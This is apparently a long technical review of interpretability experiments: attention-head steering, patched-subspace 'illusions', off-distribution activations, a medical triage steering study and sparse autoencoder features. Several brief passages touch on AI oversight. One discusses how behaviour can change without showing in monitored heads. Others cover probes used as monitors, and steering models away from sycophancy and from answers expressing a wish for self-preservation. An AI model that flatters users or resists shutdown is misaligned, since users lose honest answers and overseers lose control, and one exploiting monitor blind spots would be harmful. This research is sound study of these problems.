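The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on one measure, multiple-choice accuracy, which checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a true answer than to the false ones on a fixed list. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, though they don't consider the result rigorous evidence even for that. A model can rank the true answer highest and still write something else, because every answer on the list may be improbable.

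### One head at a time

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and trained the best edit for each one separately. The edits to five of these heads matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

They take this as further evidence against localization, since truthfulness can't be located in a single head if several heads work equally well. But the other 19 heads did not match the unrestricted edit, so location does matter when the edit is this small, even though the probes didn't identify the right heads.

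This result also helps explain the 16-head experiment. If 5 in 24 heads are enough on their own, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance (1 − (19/24)¹⁶) of containing at least one such head. The proportion is uncertain with only 24 heads tested, but the calculation suggests that comparing large sets is a poor way to find out whether location matters.

### When the aim is only control

An engineer who wants a more truthful model may not care where truthfulness sits. The choice of heads still matters to her if she uses the original edit, since editing random heads often did nothing. With the trained edit, probing for the best 16 heads would have gained her little. But the original edit needs much less data. Li and colleagues could find heads and directions with as few as 40 samples, while Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 pairs of answers.

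Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads has a bigger problem, because changes in unrelated heads can alter the behaviour without showing up in the watched ones. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability, notes that steering can push activations to values that no real input would produce, so it may show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

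*LoFiT* (2024) found that the choice of heads matters more, even for trained edits. It trains a fixed offset for each selected head, and heads chosen by its own method or by probes gave consistently better accuracy than random heads. This may be because a fixed offset is a weaker edit than one whose strength depends on the input, so its success depends more on location. The measure may also matter, since Wang and Veitch's probe-selected heads kept their slight advantage on accuracy.

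*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) falls in between. In one of its settings, a model scored 22.4% before training, 34.4% after training at 28 random heads, and 37.4% after training at 28 selected heads. Training at random heads therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that training at selected heads did. With heads chosen by a rival selection method, the model scored 32.9%, which is lower than with random heads.

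### Choosing heads by their causal effect

Probes rank heads by the information they carry, but ranking them by their effect on the output might work better. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering them to refuse requests, flatter the user less, and answer in verse.

For each behaviour, they built 50 pairs of prompts that differ slightly but lead to different long answers. In one pair, the user says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and asks for a critique. The main version of their method uses activation patching between the two prompts to measure each head's effect on the long answer, then steers the heads with the largest effects.

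Their controls were heads ranked by probes and heads chosen at random. They steered each selection at ten strengths and with 12 fractions of the heads, and a larger language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all these settings, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by patching, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes and 0.27 for random heads. Causal methods aren't always better, since ranking heads by the effect of knocking them out scored 0.26, no better than random.

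The advantage depended heavily on the edit, as the results for OLMo-13B show. One edit adds the difference between average activations, as in the original truthfulness method, and the other, ReFT, is trained.

| Behaviour | Edit | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Difference of averages | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Refusal | ReFT | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
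| Less flattery | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Less flattery | ReFT | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Verse | Difference of averages | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Verse | ReFT | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The contrast is clearest for verse. With the simple edit, heads chosen by patching had three times the success rate of random heads, while heads chosen by probes did barely better than random. With the trained edit, ReFT, random heads did better than those chosen by patching. Across all models and behaviours, at least one version of the causal method significantly beat a control in 94% of comparisons with the simple edit, but in only 44% with ReFT. Both figures are generous because a win by any of the three versions counted. The drop still fits well with Wang and Veitch's result that location matters less the better an edit can adapt to it.

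Some behaviours were so easy to steer that they could not show whether the choice of heads mattered. Steering a random 3% of heads reduced flattery in every case on the original dataset, although even the best settings succeeded only 10–30% of the time on new datasets. Steering all heads at once often worked as well as steering a selection, but sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant.

Selecting a few heads didn't reliably limit side effects either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the versions that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower scores the most. Steering every head at a low strength changed the behaviour and lowered scores only a little. This weakens one of the main practical reasons for locating a component first.

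### Better selection without a random control

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, also ranked heads by the information they carry, but replaced the linear probe with a small autoencoder trained on each head. The autoencoder compressed the head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes, and they scored the head by how well those codes separated truthful from untruthful answers. They then steered the 48 highest-scoring heads along the usual difference of averages, more strongly for heads with higher scores.

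On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, REAL improved on the original method by 20% on average and by up to 81.5%. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the original method lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. With REAL, accuracy was 44.4%, about 4 percentage points higher than without steering.

The choice of heads accounts for only part of the improvement. In Llama2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues varied the dose while steering 48 heads. The original method peaked at 35.2%. REAL's heads peaked at 38.1% with the same dose for every head, and at 42.8% with doses scaled to their scores. At each method's best dose, using REAL's heads added about 3 points, and scaling the doses added nearly 5 more.

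Zhan and colleagues compared their heads with the original method's heads, with LoFiT's and with no steering, but not with random heads. The closest they came was comparing the five highest-ranked layers with the five lowest-ranked on four other behaviours. The top layers generally gave better control, but not always by much. When they steered against answers that express a wish for self-preservation, the average probability of those answers fell from 0.534 to 0.322 at the top layers and to 0.355 at the bottom ones. The two sets of layers were almost equally effective, so the ranking was not much help in choosing where to steer for that behaviour.

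Researchers still use probe rankings. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probe accuracy to find heads linked to flattery, then steers them. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also ranks heads by probe accuracy, but keeps only those whose removal lowers the score for the unwanted behaviour. This causal filter should exclude heads that carry the information without affecting the answer. To show that the remaining heads are special, a researcher would also have to remove random heads and check how often they pass the same filter.

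## Patched subspaces: an intervention can work through a pathway the model does not use

An attention head or a layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers also search inside it for a single direction, or a subspace spanned by a few directions, that carries only the concept they want to change. They often test a candidate by patching along it. If the model then behaves as though the concept had changed, they conclude that the candidate represents the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

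### Patching along one direction

Let x be a component's activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, x′ its activation in another run, and v a unit vector. Patching along v replaces only the part of x that lies along v:

x_new = x + v vᵀ(x′ − x)

The number vᵀ(x′ − x) is the difference between the two runs' projections onto v. So the patch is equivalent to steering along v, except that the other run determines the steering strength.

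The patch can change the answer only if the two readings differ and later parts of the network respond to a change along v. But one part of v can meet the first condition while another part meets the second. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the model handles the concept somewhere else. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers don't use it. Later layers do use the second, but it is 0 on every normal input.

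Now take v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from x′ = (−1, 0) into x = (1, 0):

- x′ − x = (−2, 0)
- vᵀ(x′ − x) = −2/√2 = −√2
- x_new = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never takes on normal inputs, and the later layers respond to it. The first coordinate determined the size of the patch, but the change in the second coordinate produced the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call the first part of such a direction causally disconnected and the second part dormant. Patching along either coordinate alone would leave the output unchanged, as would patching the whole state, which gives (−1, 0).

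Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along v also changes the output, because it leaves (0.5, −0.5). A researcher who tried patching and ablation could conclude that the direction was necessary and sufficient for a behaviour in which it normally plays no part.

A search for effective directions is likely to find such combinations of disconnected and dormant coordinates. If the patched direction v makes an angle θ with the disconnected coordinate, the patch moves the dormant coordinate by cos θ sin θ times the difference between the runs, which is largest at 45°. A search that rewards changes in the output will therefore favour an equal mix of the two. Feed-forward (MLP) layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron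 activations have no effect on the layer's output.

### A working patch in a layer that does little

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small with a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". According to an earlier analysis they relied on, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task.

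The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They ran the search once on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not used in training.

The researchers measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as an average percentage. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. They also measured interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gave the wrong name, as intended. Finally, they split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that they don't.

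| What they patched | MLP neurons: difference removed | MLP neurons: interchange accuracy | Residual stream: difference removed | Residual stream: interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

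In the MLP, removing the unread part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in both checks. Its "read" part is the part that three name-copying heads can read. This split is only approximate, because later layers together read the whole residual stream.

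Other evidence also suggests that the model uses the residual-stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those three heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the attention heads and MLPs, only the signalling heads in layers 7 and 8 write different values along this direction for the two name orders. The same search method therefore found a direction the model uses in the residual stream and an unused one elsewhere.

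Makelov and colleagues then ran the search with random weights in place of the MLP's own. They trained a direction on the random network's neurons and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the original direction did. The layer's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it was evidently enough for a successful patch, whatever the layer had learned.

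### Facts again

The same researchers applied the search to 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, they tried to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching along the trained directions in MLP layers often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they patched only the part that the layer's output matrix reads, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

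This suggests how ROME can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. If neuron activity that the layer previously ignored distinguishes the subject, the edited matrix can respond to that activity by adding an output that pushes the answer towards the new object. Makelov and colleagues built a one-direction intervention to imitate each ROME edit, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the imitation that the original matrix ignored, its rewrite score fell below 0.001.

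This gives a concrete mechanism for the overriding that Hase and colleagues had proposed. It doesn't count against ROME as an editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should discover them. Normal activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a genuine representation will usually have a part that the next layer does not use.

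Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third coordinate genuinely carries the input. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the read part alone raises the output only to 1.8, so the proposed check would reject a genuine direction.

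The result of 1.8 depends on using the read part at its reduced length. When the read part is scaled to a unit vector, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes the check. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its read part points the same way. The scaled check can't separate genuine directions from illusory ones in the toy network, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues are right that the check isn't a general definition of an illusion, but their arithmetic doesn't undermine the GPT-2 results, because Makelov and colleagues scaled the parts for those.

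Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because their own studies routinely find much higher values, including about 85% in one study of Alpaca. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both points are reasonable, and a study can report both measures.

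Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is more serious. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Success shows only that some direction can transfer one particular answer, which is unsurprising with thousands of dimensions available. The criticism doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

Much of the dispute is over whether to call the MLP's 46.7% effect an illusion or a fact about geometry, and the choice of term does not change the experimental results. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got interchange accuracies of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results. They also agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

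The substantive disagreement is about what counts as a real part of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one, but reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which have different functions. They also consider that the MLP may contain two subspaces that both carry name position and normally cancel out. The experiment with random weights, which haven't learned anything, makes this less plausible as an account of what the model learned.

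### Activations that normal inputs never produce

In the two-coordinate example, the patch worked by producing a state that no normal input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many interventions do this. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports measurements of three methods in real models: patching with a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution, even when they reliably produced the intended behaviour.

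How far an intervention moves a state doesn't by itself show whether the move affects the output. In the two-coordinate example, moving (1, 0) to (5, 0) takes the state far outside its normal range but has no effect, because no later computation uses the first coordinate, while a shorter move from (1, 0) to (1, −1) changes the output.

Grant and colleagues give a worked case with a difference of averages. A small network assigns an input to class A if the summed activity of three units is positive, and otherwise to class B. The third unit is silent on every normal input from either class:

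unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The two normal class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A only because unit 3 now has an activity of 0.5. Adding it to the second class B state works through unit 1, which is also active for one of the normal class A states. A success rate of 100% would not show that only one of the two changes used a normal pathway.

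They suggest moving the altered state back to the nearest mixture of normal class A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it doesn't, but the check also removes the effect that worked through unit 1. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't assign to class A, because an average of two normal states isn't always a normal state. Recording which units become active is more informative here.

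Abnormal states can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, the first altered state still produces class A in most contexts, but it produces a third class once a separate context input exceeds 0.75. A normal state would need a larger context input to produce that class. Nobody can test every context, and a researcher who tested only low values of this input would miss the side effect.

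Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by penalizing the distance between altered activations and the average of normal activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the altered activations more normal without reducing interchange accuracy. In small synthetic networks, interventions that produced more abnormal activations during training were less accurate on a new set of classes, and distance explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy. This is some evidence that distance from normal activations could help predict whether an intervention will transfer, but it comes only from very simple networks.

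### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search is one method of causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task, maps its variables to parts of the network's activations, and checks whether changing those parts has the same effect as changing the variables. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. Some concepts may not have a linear representation, which is a reason to consider more flexible maps.

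*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, the check becomes trivial, because under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by working out the algorithm's variable from the activations and sending the altered state to an activation that produces the required answer.

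The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map might be extremely overfitted. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the indirect object task, nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

Flexible maps can also remove evidence about location. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, accuracy for the same algorithms was almost perfect at every layer, so it no longer distinguished one layer from another.

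Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this particular failure, but the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 Small was linear and had only one dimension. A simple map is therefore not enough to show that a patch uses the model's normal pathway.

### What a causal test has to include

A random direction of the same size is too weak a control for a direction found by training. Training searches a huge space for anything that changes the output, so its best result will nearly always beat a random one. A fairer control is to repeat the whole search, with the same data and the same kind of map, on a component with random weights. If that search succeeds equally well, the patch is only weak evidence of what the component learned. For the same reason, the final test needs new examples, and it should count changed answers as well as shifts in logits.

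The researcher also has to find out how the effect reaches the output. In an MLP layer, the output matrix shows which part of a direction can affect the rest of the model, so patching that part alone is an easy check. The residual stream has no such clean division, so the researcher can instead check which earlier components write to the direction on normal inputs and which later ones respond to it. Patching the whole component is useful in both places, but a failure isn't conclusive, because the patch also replaces other information and real contributions can cancel.

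Finally, the test should compare the altered activations with normal ones and look for units that become active only under the intervention. In the two-coordinate example, this would reveal the value of −1 in a coordinate that is otherwise always 0. In a large model, the comparison can show that a patch has pushed activations outside their normal range, but it cannot show that every state within that range is safe.

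An engineer who only wants to change the output may still use a dormant pathway, because intervening on it does change the output. But the patched direction may not help her monitor the behaviour, because the model produces that behaviour by another route on normal inputs. Normal inputs also don't show how later layers will respond when the pathway becomes active, so she has to test the intervention in the contexts where she plans to use it.

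## Medical triage: detecting a hazard in the activations without correcting the answer

Patching experiments mostly use short prompts with one right next word. Medical triage is closer to practical use, because a model has to read a message about a patient and decide whether anyone needs to act. An intervention that catches more emergencies is useful only if the model still catches the ones it caught before and doesn't raise alarms over harmless messages. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four interventions on two models. One model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that interpretability methods don't reliably correct a model's errors and suggested that the limits may be fundamental, but their results support a narrower conclusion.

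### The probe and the answers

The study used 400 cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

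Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes on its activations to predict the physicians' labels. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

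The researchers compare two different measures when they report a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. They subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC, but AUROC measures ranking, while a detection rate depends on the chosen threshold. The probe's accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

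The 45% is less reliable. The prompt told the model that a care coordinator had shared the message, so it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list of phrases. With a better list, 105 hazards count as detected, so in about half of the 79 "missed" cases the model had recommended action in other words. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison between steered and unsteered answers, because the same list applies to both. But steering that only changed the wording to "call your doctor" would count as a correction.

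### Corrections and disruptions

A correction is a missed hazard that the model detects after the intervention, and a disruption is a detected hazard that it then misses. The net gain is corrections minus disruptions.

The first intervention used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. For each case, the researchers adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with its kind of hazard. Oddly, switching these concepts off gave their best result with fixed settings.

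The other interventions used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and set 20 hazard-related features to their average values on detected hazards. They call the remaining two "activation patching" and the "truthfulness separator vector", but both steer along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, at layers 22 and 23.

| Intervention | Corrections | Disruptions | Net gain |
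|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B, physician-written cases** | | | |
| Hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts at high values seen on detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, all cases** | | | |
| Hazard features of the autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random features of the autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
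| Layer 22 direction, dose 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 direction, dose 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, dose 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator vector, dose 5 | not given | not given | +10 |
| Separator vector, dose 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, dose 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, dose 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Random direction, dose 10 | not completed | not completed | unknown |

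Switching off the relevant concepts corrected fewer hazards than switching off random ones, and both did more harm than good. Counting only the corrections would make the concept interventions look useful.

The effect of random concepts is surprising, since 99.92% of concept activations were already below 0.01. Random sampling may explain it. The baseline answers were sampled, and Basu and colleagues mention switching to deterministic answers only for the two steering experiments in Qwen. Suppose Steerling-8B answered every case again, with the same 47-in-132 chance of detecting each hazard. It would then detect about 30 of the 85 hazards it had missed (85 × 47/132) and miss about 30 of the 47 it had detected (47 × 85/132). The random control's counts, 26 and 29, are close to these. Running the unmodified model twice would have shown how many answers change without any intervention.

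Such changes cancel out on average in the net gain. A random control is still necessary because a disturbance in any direction can make a model generally more or less likely to raise an alarm. In Qwen at dose 5, the random direction caused a net loss of six detections, while the separator vector caused a net gain of 10, a difference of 16 cases. At dose 1, neither had a net effect.

The best result, at dose 10, has no such control because the researchers ran out of their allotted computing time. The comparison at dose 5 makes it likely that the direction matters, but the advantage over a control at dose 10 is unknown. The net gain was still rising at the highest dose, so the experiment didn't find the maximum gain from this kind of steering.

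A more serious problem is that the net gain counts only hazards. A model that answered "call 911" to every message would correct all 79 missed hazards, disrupt no correct detections and score +79. Basu and colleagues report Qwen's false alarms before steering but not after. The gain of 15 could therefore mean that steering made Qwen better at distinguishing hazards from harmless messages, or just that it made Qwen raise the alarm more often.

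### What the probe may have detected

Most of the hazards came from the physician-written cases (132 of 144), but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases did. A probe that recognized only the source of a case, and gave every physician-written case the same high score, would already do well. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

(132/144 × 188/256) + ½ × (132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256) ≈ 0.83

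The study reports the models' baseline performance for each source separately, but the probe's only for both together. The combined figure still limits how much the source can explain. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 1.8% of hazard–harmless pairs in the wrong order. About 24% of the pairs consist of two physician-written cases. Even if all the errors were among these, the AUROC for physician-written cases would be above 0.92, assuming the researchers calculated the overall figure from all 400 cases at once. Pairs of two real messages make up only 6% of the total, so the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only about 0.7 for real messages. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of message a clinic would want to use the probe on.

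The probe may also have relied mostly on vocabulary. It used activations averaged over all the input tokens, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where that average reflects little more than which words the message contains. This makes it hard to assess the claim that the model "knows" about the hazard.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on typical phrasing and trigger words, and did poorly once the researchers controlled for these. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning, each represented by a different benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 100% to chance when they removed the differences predictable from the benchmark and the format. With only one benchmark per type, this was bound to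 happen, so the experiment can't show that the model doesn't represent types of reasoning. Their steering test is more informative, and in it five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the direction they had located.

Researchers can fix this by varying the label and the source independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this by training a probe on test-like and ordinary requests, each written in both a benchmark format and a casual one. For triage, researchers could write a harmless version of each hazardous case in the same style. They could also train the probe on physician-written cases and test it on real messages, although 12 real hazards are too few for a precise result.

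Such a test could well show a drop. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes in four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties and 0.10 on new writing styles, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on questions from two other collections.

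### The researchers steered something else

The interventions in Qwen didn't act on what the probe had found, although the study's title contrasts near-perfect representations with failed corrections. The probe read an average over the whole message, while the steering changed only the last token. The probe separated hazards from harmless cases, but nobody tried steering along the hazard direction. The steering used a separator vector instead, which distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. Its cosine similarity with the hazard direction was 0.50, so only a quarter of its squared length lay along that direction.

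Steering towards detected hazards is still sensible, because it targets the model's behaviour and not the physicians' label. Probes for a model's own decisions can lead to successful steering. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), for example, probes predicted from the activations whether a model would call an external tool, and steering could reverse the decision.

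In the triage study, however, the evidence that the vector predicts behaviour is weak. The vector separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, but the researchers describe no held-out cases and appear to have calculated and evaluated it on the same 144 hazards. Because each activation has 3,584 numbers, some of that separation could come from chance differences between the two groups. A good control would be to shuffle the labels, recalculate the vector and repeat both the measurement and the steering.

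The autoencoder experiment is the least informative of the four. The autoencoder had 16,384 units but was trained on only 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per unit. About 1,455 units were active on each token, so clamping 20 of them may have changed very little. The features were also chosen because they are active on hazards, and these may not be the ones that produce a warning. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they found no change in any condition, even with random features, whereas a random direction at dose 1 changed 14 classifications, so the intervention may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended. A positive control, in which the same code changes a behaviour known to be easy to steer, would have helped rule this out.

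### A second medical study

Liu (2026) ran more of these controls in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,273 medical exam questions and focused on those the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type.

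None of 29 steering settings reliably improved the model's answers, although steering changed 38–56% of answers in the conditions that Liu examined more closely. Steering towards refusal with the same code worked, which makes a programming error unlikely. Removing the failure direction corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The direction therefore passed a causal test, but removing it made the model worse. One possible reason is that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs to answer correctly.

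A small trained network that adjusted the activations did better, correcting 140 answers and disrupting 104. This net gain of 2.8 points suggests that using a fixed direction was part of the problem, though the gain is modest given how many answers the network disrupted.

The activations were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a similar AUROC of 0.635 without access to the activations, but the changed prompt made its answers less accurate.

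### How to judge whether interpretability is useful

Orgad, Barez and colleagues are more optimistic in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), published two months after the triage study. They argue that the field mainly lacks standards for evaluating its methods, not the methods themselves. They think researchers should propose a specific action and show that it achieves something outside interpretability research. An intervention should also beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in other models and settings, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

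The separator vector hasn't met these standards. Basu and colleagues tested it in one model on one task and didn't report false alarms. They tried a safety reminder in the prompt only with Steerling-8B, so nobody knows whether a reminder would have helped Qwen more than steering did. But a claim that steering can't work needs equally good evidence. Testing one weak autoencoder, and one direction at two neighbouring layers, isn't enough to establish "fundamental limitations".

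Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that they improve on simpler methods. Some of the successes they cite also need qualification. For example, they list fact editing as well-validated work that grew out of an insight into MLP layers, but Hase and colleagues showed that edits can succeed even when tracing has not found the right layer.

The two sides agree on a more modest use, which is flagging doubtful cases. Orgad and colleagues count deciding when to trust a model as an action, including passing doubtful answers to another system or a person. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review, which requires no steering.

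A high AUROC isn't enough for that job either. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for such monitors, found that AUROC can rank them differently than the resulting safety violations do. Even a perfect classifier can use a limited safety budget badly. A test of a triage monitor should therefore fix the number of messages staff can review and count the emergencies that still get through. It should also use a realistic mix of messages, since hazards made up 36% of the triage study's cases but only 6% of its real messages.

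## Sparse autoencoder features: a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

In the triage study, clamping features of one small autoencoder changed none of Qwen's answers. In larger tests by other researchers, with better autoencoders and hundreds of concepts, features that detected a concept well were often poor at making the model write about it.

### How an autoencoder represents an activation

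Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations at one location, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two steps as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector a, with one entry per feature, and σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder approximately reconstructs x from the few features that remain active. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number of active features. Most of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A common autoencoder size is 16,384 features, while the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions.

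Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Suppose a feature has the encoder vector (1, 0) and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Without bias terms, the activation (2, 1) gives the feature an activity of 2, so the feature adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction.

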